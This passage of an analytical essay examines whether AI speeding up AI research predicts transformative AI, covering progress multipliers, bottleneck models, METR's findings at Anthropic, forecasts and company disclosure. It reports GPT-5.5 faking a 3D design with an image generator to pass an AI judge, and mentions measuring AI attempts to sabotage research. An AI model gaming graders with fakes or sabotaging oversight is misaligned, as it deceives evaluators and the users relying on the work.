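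Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason not to wait for economic growth before taking AI seriously. It is a weaker reason to watch research uplift, because an AI system could become politically powerful without speeding up AI research much. He is also forecasting something different from transformative AI. Growth is part of what forecasters of transformative AI are trying to predict, even if it is a late sign of danger.

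Christiano's test can be settled only after output has doubled in a year. He now expects AI capabilities to improve much faster within a year or two, which does not contradict the test because factories and supply chains may take longer to respond. But if AI systems became far more capable than people while growth stayed near 3%, his 2018 reasoning about weaker systems would look doubtful.

### What developers' revenue shows

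AI companies' revenue rose steeply in 2025 and 2026, at the same time as uplift. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current sales projected over a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In August 2026, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by the end of July.

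People outside AI companies seem to have been paying for AI on a large scale before anyone could clearly measure its effect on AI research. OpenAI was already selling billions of dollars' worth of AI in 2024, when code output per engineer at Anthropic was still flat.

Revenue is only partly a broad economic effect, so this is only partial evidence against the ordering claim. Customers in many industries buy AI, and they would not keep paying so much if they found it useless, but the surveys suggest that many have yet to see a return. Some may be experimenting, or buying because their competitors do. Others may gain much more than they pay, so revenue could overstate or understate what AI adds to the economy.

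The sums are also small next to the world economy. Annual revenue of $100 billion is about 0.1% of world output. If it tripled every year, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and nearly two in the third. AI companies could grow very fast for years with little visible effect on total output. Such an effect would be far short of the four-year doubling of output that Christiano had in mind and the widespread job losses that Epoch AI expects.

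The evidence so far fits the claim that research uplift comes before clear gains in productivity and growth. The broader claim, that AI's effects appear inside AI companies before any sign of them in the economy, is wrong. Sales and investment also came before clear productivity and growth gains, and outsiders can follow them more easily than a company's research. Uplift is worth watching for its timing only if it shows something that sales and investment do not, such as whether AI progress itself is speeding up.

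The rise in revenue also doesn't settle which ordering is right, because more capable models would raise both sales and research uplift, whether or not either caused the other. It would be stronger evidence if productivity in the wider economy or the pace of AI progress rose well before the other. Epoch AI's view would gain support if ordinary firms became much more productive while the progress multiplier stayed close to one, and Chan and colleagues' view would if AI progress became several times faster while productivity elsewhere barely changed.

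## From faster AI research to transformative AI

AI research could become several times faster without changing the rest of the economy much. This would happen if the abilities that improve algorithms were of little use to hospitals, builders and law firms.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by dividing AI's capabilities into narrow ones, which help improve algorithms, and broad ones, which produce value across the economy. Better algorithms can raise both, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so this feedback loop can be just as strong even if broad capabilities hardly improve.

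Algorithms accelerate if the loop's total strength is above one, as before. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition gains a third term:

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) + d log ε(C₂,A) / d log A > 1

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is how fast it rises, and C₁ and C₂ are narrow and broad capabilities. Each ε is an elasticity, so ε(C₂,A) is the percentage gain in broad capabilities when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The first two terms are the strength of the loop. The third, the superelasticity, measures how the gain in broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. In words, the speedup in algorithmic progress must exceed the decline in its value for other work.

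Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, but each 1% rise in efficiency reduces ε(C₂,A) by 0.5%. The sum is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the condition fails. After efficiency has doubled ten times, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, but each further 1% adds only 1/32 as much to broad capabilities. Broad capabilities are then growing at an eighth of their original rate, despite the boom in AI research.

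For this to happen, the link between algorithms and broad capabilities has to keep getting weaker. If the link were weak but constant, the third term would be zero and broad capabilities would accelerate too, from a slower start. Cunningham and colleagues think the link might keep weakening if ordinary scaling were enough for AI to overtake people at improving algorithms but a shortage of data held AI back elsewhere. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

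For AI capabilities in general, their best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero, because ECI scores have risen steadily with each doubling of training compute. But the ECI may miss much of what employers pay for. They still think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could bring breakthroughs in mathematics, software and computational chemistry while messier fields moved slowly.

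### Why progress might or might not carry over

The best reason to expect narrow progress to spread to other kinds of work is that AI researchers can work on learning itself. A method that let a model learn a job from a tenth of the examples would help with accounting as much as with coding. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores could find such a method by accident, perhaps one that let models keep learning while in use. Fully automating research would also require general skills that most other jobs need, but today's agents might improve algorithms for some time without those skills, by making many small changes whose effects are easy to measure.

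The main reason for doubt is that, as Chan and colleagues explain, recent progress in mathematics and coding came from models generating their own attempts and learning from whether they succeeded. Older sources of training data may not be enough in other fields. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI systems do better than any person.

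Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far training on checkable answers carries over to other tasks. They trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, with a program checking its answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, with its replies scored by a separate model trained on human preferences.

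The mathematics copy got much better at coding, although its prompts contained almost no programming. Its score on a test of short programs rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, about the same as the conversation copy's. In open-ended conversation, its win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9%, while the conversation copy's reached 61.2%. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored 30.3%, so adding more of them did not close that gap. The conversation copy, however, nearly matched the mathematics copy at mathematics.

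Some gains carried over in both directions, but training on tasks with checkable answers was a poor substitute for feedback on open-ended quality. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and conversation is much simpler than running a project, so the gap may be a different size in commercial systems.

If the result holds for larger models, developers will need reliable ways to score work that has no single right answer. A building design is harder to score reliably than a chat reply. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these evaluators with an AI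 judge. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%.

In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, while its actual 3D model was crude. A judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file. A company that trained AI models on such a judge's scores might teach them to produce convincing fakes. The judge was still useful for comparing AI models, because it ranked them in nearly the right order.

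### Recent results on messy work

In autumn 2025, the best models could answer very hard competition mathematics questions with high accuracy, but the best agent completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour time horizon on METR's tasks but completed 4.2% of these projects.

Project length does not explain the difference, because models do no worse on freelance projects that took a professional longer. They can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A longer time horizon in software is therefore a poor guide to how much other work AI can do.

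Long, messy computer tasks are much harder for AI agents than short ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on an older test whose tasks typically take a person about two minutes. On XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where the median task takes about 1.6 hours, it completes 20.6%. In one task, an agent has to file an expenses claim, find the right amount among messy receipts, respond to an email that arrives halfway through and ask the user about an inconsistency. The agents tested could operate the software well enough, but they forgot requirements, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes.

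Scores on this kind of work are rising quickly, although few of the comparisons are like for like.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | How comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0*, partial credit | GPT-5.6 Sol, 65.7% | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% | OpenAI tested both the same way |
| *OSWorld 2.0*, whole tasks | Claude Opus 4.8, 20.6% | Claude Fable 5.1, 41.7% | Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading |
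| Remote Labor Index | Best agent at launch, 2.5% | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | Later agents had better tools |

The first row comes from OpenAI, which also found that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, down from 75. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists the Fable 5.1 score with a warning about the changes. Partial credit makes the models look better than they are. Epoch AI defines it as the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, whereas a task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them. An expenses claim with nine correct fields and one wrong amount would earn most of the partial credit, but the employer might still reject it.

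Even the best of the newest models passes only 45.9% of the long professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 55 sub-industries. A grader can verify the outcomes of these tasks, so difficulty in checking the final result can't fully explain the failures.

These results give no sign that broad progress is stalling. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in less than a year, though some of the rise came from better tools and a second agent that criticised each draft. But the results are weak evidence about transfer, because developers may have trained their models directly on this kind of work. They also predate any self-sustaining acceleration, so they can't show whether broad capabilities would keep up with one.

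### What the slowest tasks do to progress in medicine

AI that is good at a wide range of work could still make little difference to fields that depend on laboratories and patients. In Benjamin Jones's model, research in any field consists of many tasks, and progress depends on a kind of average of the output on each:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output on a task, and θ (theta) sets how much the slow tasks limit the overall result. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and a huge gain on one task greatly raises the result. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest values. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1. If one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean only rises from 1 to 2.

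Jones's main example sets θ at −1 and assumes that a third of the research budget goes to machines and other non-labour inputs. If all the tasks those inputs perform became instant and free, research would go 1.5 times as fast with the same people. The laboratory could then spend the money it saved on the remaining tasks, speeding up research by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. But AI can't replace every microscope, building and chemical. If it could do only half of the non-labour tasks, the total speedup would be a factor of 1.44, even with infinite intelligence.

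Automating tasks that people do helps far more. The table shows the results of Jones's formula if machines, including AI, become infinitely productive at everything they do.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of about 10 to 20. To reach that speed on his assumptions, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of people's research tasks, however productive it was at the tasks it did. If it took over 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now. If it took over 80%, ten times would be enough.

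To develop a cancer drug, researchers identify a mutation, work out the structure of the protein involved, find a compound that disrupts it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. The AI system AlphaFold radically improved the prediction of protein structures, but Jones argues that this does little by itself to speed up drug design. An AI system that was brilliant at chemistry would also do little if each promising compound still needed years of trials. But mathematics and software design could speed up enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking.

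The slow fields then limit overall progress a second time. A cure for one cancer adds only a little to average lifespan if heart disease and dementia remain. Similarly, industries with slow productivity growth limit growth in the whole economy. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, and it means transformative AI would have to speed up most kinds of research.

Jones draws his value of θ partly from a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Their median estimate was about −1, but it came from comparing people working together, so it may be wrong for machines. Jones also cites economics, where a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced nearly that much faster.

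His model may understate what AI could do, because it holds the list of tasks and the research budget fixed. AI that could predict which drugs would fail might save years of trials, and governments and companies would probably spend more on research if each dollar achieved more. But the model's speed-ups are only the initial ones, and the long-run gains will be smaller if ideas get harder to find as a field advances.

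### A speed-up that does not compound

Even if the loop never sustains itself, AI may speed up AI progress by a fixed factor. If progress is s times as fast for d years and returns to its old pace before transformative AI arrives, the arrival comes (s − 1) × d years sooner. The table shows how much sooner transformative AI would arrive if it were ten years away at the old pace.

| Speed-up in AI progress | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 3 years | Lasts until transformative AI |
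|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.5 times | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 2 years | 6 years | 6.7 years |
| 10 times | 9 years | 9 years | 9 years |

A small speed-up in AI research has to last for many years to matter much, while a tenfold one needs to last only a year. It therefore matters whether a jump in research speed ends within months or lasts. At the progress multipliers calculated earlier for Anthropic, from 1.07 to 1.53, transformative AI would arrive between eight months and three and a half years sooner if the whole field had the same uplift and kept it throughout.

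Forecasters in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered a larger speed-up, in which AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. They gave this an 18% chance in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Such a threefold speed-up would bring transformative AI forward by four years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Both groups made these forecasts before agents took over much of the work at AI companies in 2026.

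The table assumes that faster AI progress shortens the whole ten years. Suppose instead that the AI is five years away, and that drug trials, new factories and slow adoption by firms take another five. Tripling the speed of AI progress would then save 3.3 years instead of 6.7, and faster AI research alone could not save more than five. To save more, the AI would have to speed up the second stage too, and whether it could do so depends on its broad capabilities.

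The effect on the economy could also be permanent but modest. Jones thinks AI might much more easily speed up technological progress by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5 than by a factor of ten. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's instead of about 15 times. After ten years, people would be only about 8% better off than without the change.

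## How well research uplift predicts transformative AI

A good early indicator comes soon enough for people to act on it, seldom gives a false alarm or misses the event, and rests on figures that outsiders can check. Economists can test a recession indicator against many past recessions, but nobody can test research uplift this way because transformative AI has not happened yet. Forecasters can only work out how uplift would behave in different futures and check how well it has tracked AI progress so far.

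### The level and the trend

Suppose transformative AI is six years away at today's pace, and an AI company publishes its progress multiplier at the end of each year. The table shows two invented futures.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Transformative AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 years |
| World B | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.1 years |

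In world A, the first four years bring as much progress as 5.5 years at the old pace (1.1 + 1.2 + 1.4 + 1.8). The remaining half-year's worth takes about ten weeks.

After two years, the company has published the same figures in both worlds. A forecaster who looked only at the latest level, 1.2, would have no reason to expect transformative AI sooner in one world than in the other. The third figure differs between the two worlds, and it is published about 14 months before transformative AI arrives in world A.

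That warning depends on accurate measurement. If the company's figures could be off by 20% in either direction, the true value could be 1.2 when it publishes 1.4, so the forecaster would have to wait for the fourth figure, 1.8, which comes ten weeks before the end.

The progress multiplier also doesn't measure how far away transformative AI is at today's pace. If that distance were three years instead of six, transformative AI would arrive after about 2.5 years in both worlds, because the multipliers would have little time to diverge. If it were 12 years and world A's multiplier stayed at 2.6, transformative AI would arrive after 6.5 years in world A and 10 in world B. So even a forecaster who knew the multiplier's whole path in world A, but not whether transformative AI was three or 12 years away at today's pace, could only predict its arrival to within a four-year range. Narrowing that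 range would take other evidence, such as tests of how well AI does ordinary jobs.

### Uplift and AI progress in 2026

Most measures of uplift rose sharply in 2026, including the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led. By autumn, staff using the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the best public ECI score kept rising by about 14 to 16 points a year, much as it had since 2024.

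In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that runaway AI progress is close. One of his main arguments is that AI progress has not visibly accelerated, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on Noahpinion, the blog that published his essay.

Naam also looks at how often AI succeeds without human help. OpenAI's models did so 86% of the time on research tasks at the company that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and did no better in July than in the months before. By contrast, Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR's coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ, but concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than benchmarks suggest.

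He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This agrees with the more cautious estimates given earlier of how much each ECI point adds to research effort.

These are good reasons to doubt that runaway AI progress is imminent, but they cast less doubt on whether AI is speeding up research. METR found that researchers at Anthropic gained mainly from using AI as an assistant. A model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher hours, so a measure of what AI does alone could stay flat while uplift rises.

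The ECI's steady rise has two other possible explanations. Faster research may take time to reach the public, because a company has to train, test and release a model before its score counts. Or uplift may have made up for a slowdown elsewhere. If the ECI would have risen by only 12 points a year without AI's help and rose by 15 with it, the progress multiplier would be 1.25, even though the trend looked unchanged. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, which provides some support for the second explanation.

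The evidence for a delay is now stronger. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range was wider, from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

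If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old pace, which makes the progress multiplier about 1.6. METR's wider range gives a multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.1. The estimates from the spring surveys and code counts ran from 1.07 to 1.53, so the multiplier has probably risen. The method used for those estimates would convert the 12-fold gain that staff reported to a multiplier between 1.6 and 2.3. The overlap with METR's range is only mildly reassuring, because METR considered the staff's answers very weak evidence.

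Much of the acceleration was invisible from outside. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The estimated speed-up rose as Anthropic and METR included newer models, from at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, and then to 1.9 when METR added models that Anthropic had not yet released.

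METR's result is uncertain, partly because the AECI covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate progress on other work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The result supports a link between uplift and faster AI progress, but it provides little evidence that broad capabilities or economic effects will follow.

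The timing also makes uplift look less like an early sign, because no published measure of it clearly rose before AI progress sped up. In METR's comparison, the faster progress began in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February 2026. Code output was already rising in late 2025, so some measures of uplift may have risen at the same time as progress.

### False alarms and missed signals

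Faster AI progress can have causes other than uplift. In 2024 the ECI began rising nearly twice as fast, going from about 8 points a year to about 15, before studies had clearly shown that AI made AI researchers faster. Epoch AI tests for acceleration with several measures, including the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics benchmarks. Agreement among these measures would be stronger evidence of a real acceleration, but it would not show what caused it.

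Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, built a model of how such signs can mislead in both directions. Each improvement in AI's research ability makes later research more productive, but it also leaves harder problems to solve. Burtsev expresses the balance between these effects as a ratio:

R = χa/σ

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that still benefits the next system after testing, integration and training, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

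Suppose a lucky discovery puts a company slightly ahead of its expected path. The lead grows from one generation of AI to the next if R is above one and shrinks if R is below one. As an invented example, let *a* be 3 and σ be 2. If only half of each gain reaches the next system, R is 0.75. If the company gets better at testing and using what its agents produce, so that 80% reaches the next system, R rises past one, to 1.2, without any jump in its models' abilities.

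In the simplest version of the model, hiring more people and buying more chips speed up progress but leave R unchanged, so progress can be fast without any amplification.

Amplification can also begin too slowly for any measurement at an AI company to detect. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R peaks at about 1.06 and falls below one again well before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Even at the peak, his formula implies that a small lead would take more than a century to double.

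Yet AGI arrives after about 13 years in this scenario, compared with 24 years without feedback. If the feedback were 7% weaker, R would never reach the threshold of one, but AGI would arrive only about six months later under Burtsev's equations. The arrival date therefore depends more on the total strength of the feedback over the years than on whether R crosses the threshold. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so neither date is a forecast.

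The length of a development cycle also limits how quickly amplification can happen. If R were 1.5 and an improvement took six months to lead to better research, a lead would take at least ten months to double, however many researchers and chips the company had.

A measurement inside one company could miss feedback that runs through several. Suppose two identical companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each learns enough from the other to add 0.4. The combined R is then 1.1, so gains would amplify across the industry even though neither company could sustain them alone. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, so it could not determine whether this is happening.

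Burtsev recommends measuring whether gains in AI's research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains. This would require data from several generations of models and knowing what caused each gain.

A slow trend could also steepen suddenly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, points out that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, yet by 2026 one had reportedly solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He thinks persistence helps in AI research as it does in mathematics, and that AI could get better at research as quickly. Naam's figures for unaided work would then look unremarkable until shortly before AI could do most research alone. But many AI ideas have to be tested in expensive experiments, which proofs don't need, so mathematics may be a poor guide.

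### Forecasts that use uplift

The forecasts of a threefold acceleration mentioned earlier come from a pilot study that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. METR also examined how various kinds of evidence would change forecasts. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on other questions. The table shows the median chance they gave that effective compute would grow for two years before 2029 at three times its 2018–2024 rate.

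| Evidence | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond what they knew | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people on the day-long tasks in the benchmark RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some remained much more sceptical |

Success on RE-Bench, an early sign, barely changed the forecasts because many participants already expected it by 2027. The panel's verdict would be much more informative to the experts, but it might come only when the acceleration was close or already under way.

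The groups disagreed far more about what would follow. METR asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving in a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median estimate was over 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when asked to suppose that AI progress became three or ten times as fast, but a gap remained. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, whereas superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. Evidence of uplift would therefore leave much of the disagreement about transformative AI unresolved.

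The study had only 18 participants, and their answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more, so it is only suggestive evidence of how forecasters think. Its estimates of a threefold acceleration may also have been too low. The ECI's pace nearly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's pace on the AECI has nearly doubled again since October 2025. Together, these increases come to more than three times the pace before 2024. This comparison is rough because it mixes two indices and relies on a single company for the second increase. The new pace would also have to last for two years to count as the acceleration the study asked about.

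People who followed uplift closely were surprised too. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

After METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. Its 2026 forecasts also drew on time horizons and AI companies' revenue. thezvi thinks the group's new dates are slightly too early. He puts the chance that a superhuman system able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the expected date.

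He also asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. Several of them changed their minds in response to the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had measured something different.

Forecasters can also reach opposite conclusions from different measures. thezvi thinks events are several months ahead of *AI 2027* because the speed-up at Anthropic has already reached about 2x. Naam thinks they are far behind, because *AI 2027* predicted that by July 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks lasting 11 hours, and he puts the task length at OpenAI at about 15 minutes. Both could be right about their own measure if AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The speed of progress matters more directly for predicting when transformative AI will arrive, but the length of tasks AI can do unaided is a better guide to how close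 it is to replacing researchers.

Revenue provides a partial check, because it depends on what customers will pay. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd used both revenue and uplift to look for an acceleration in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing fast enough to multiply by 81 in a year. Todd thought this growth was unsustainable because the company could not get enough compute. Some of it may also have come from customers switching from OpenAI, which would not mean that AI was improving faster.

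In May 2026, Clark forecast a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help, as Cunningham and colleagues report. Even if that happens, forecasters would still have to estimate how quickly such systems would change the rest of the economy.

### Who defines and publishes the figures

AI companies decide which figures to publish and how to define them. Dean Ball, writing on Hyperdimensional, expects the automation of AI research to happen almost entirely out of public view, and not as one recognisable event. Outsiders may therefore not see the trend or any obvious turning point.

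Companies have reasons to both exaggerate and understate uplift. A high figure can impress investors and recruits, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR did its work. But it can also alarm regulators or trigger a company's own safety rules. thezvi reports that Cotra, after reading METR's report, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

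Giving outside researchers access helps with some of this. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data on training and compute, and interviews with staff. But it kept the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

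METR's judgement is more independent than a company's own, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The judgement also came late, about four months after Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models in July.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Many concern whether people can still oversee the research, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage it. Others would help with forecasting. Cunningham and colleagues have a similar list for estimating how strong the feedback loop is. The table gives the proposals that would help forecasters most.

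| Measure | Proposed by | What it would help show |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, year by year | Chan, Padarath and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues | Whether software is improving faster |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI | Cunningham and colleagues | How far a gain in staff output raises total research effort |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Cunningham and colleagues | How much AI contributes to discoveries |
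| How researchers spend their time | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Which tasks AI has taken over and which still need people |
| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | Whether people still improve the results |
| Actions that AI may take without human approval | Chan, Padarath and colleagues | How much the company relies on AI in practice |

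The compute needed to reach a fixed score is probably the most valuable of these for testing the forecasting argument, because it measures software progress directly and doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Cunningham and colleagues would need companies to disclose how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024. They would also like measurements at several scales, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. Researchers would still have to compare the figure with changes in staff and experimental compute before crediting AI with the improvement.

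The same group would also like a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from a more capable model. It would measure the rise in research effort from each extra ECI point, which is the weakest part of the current estimates. The trial could compare two recent models, so nobody would have to work without AI, the requirement that made METR's trials so hard to run.

Each measure can mislead if used alone. A company's staff could shrink because AI replaced people or because the company ran short of money. Spending could shift from staff to chips because of automation or because the company wants larger training runs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together.

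They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, and reporting on a schedule would stop companies from waiting until their figures looked good. But a total could hide a rapid acceleration at one company, which may be the most important thing to detect. Outside researchers could also estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, though less precisely.

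### How pauses break the link

Even an accurate measure of uplift can fail to predict when transformative AI will arrive, because people can decide to slow or pause development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 over safety concerns. In world A of the invented example, a one-year pause would delay transformative AI from 4.2 years to 5.2, slightly later than in world B.

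Evidence of high uplift also makes a pause more likely. Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was still working inside Anthropic. According to thezvi, Christiano wants developers to pause until they have much better security and better ways of making AI systems do what people intend. If a pause prevented a dangerous acceleration, the warning could later look like a false alarm even though it had worked.

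How a pause affects the figures depends on what the company pauses. If it stops releasing its best models but keeps using them in research, uplift continues while public scores understate progress. If it stops its own researchers from using them, uplift falls even though the models are as capable as before. If it pauses only its largest training runs, it may keep finding better algorithms, and its next large run could then bring an unusually big jump in capability.

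A pause by one company would delay transformative AI less if its rivals carried on. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. The Trump administration had been hands-off before it reacted to Mythos, and Cunningham and colleagues think its reaction is a reason to give political barriers more weight. They add that even minor limits on releasing models would slow revenue growth, and therefore the purchase of more chips. Forecasters can't predict these decisions from measures of uplift, so they have to estimate the chance and length of a pause separately.
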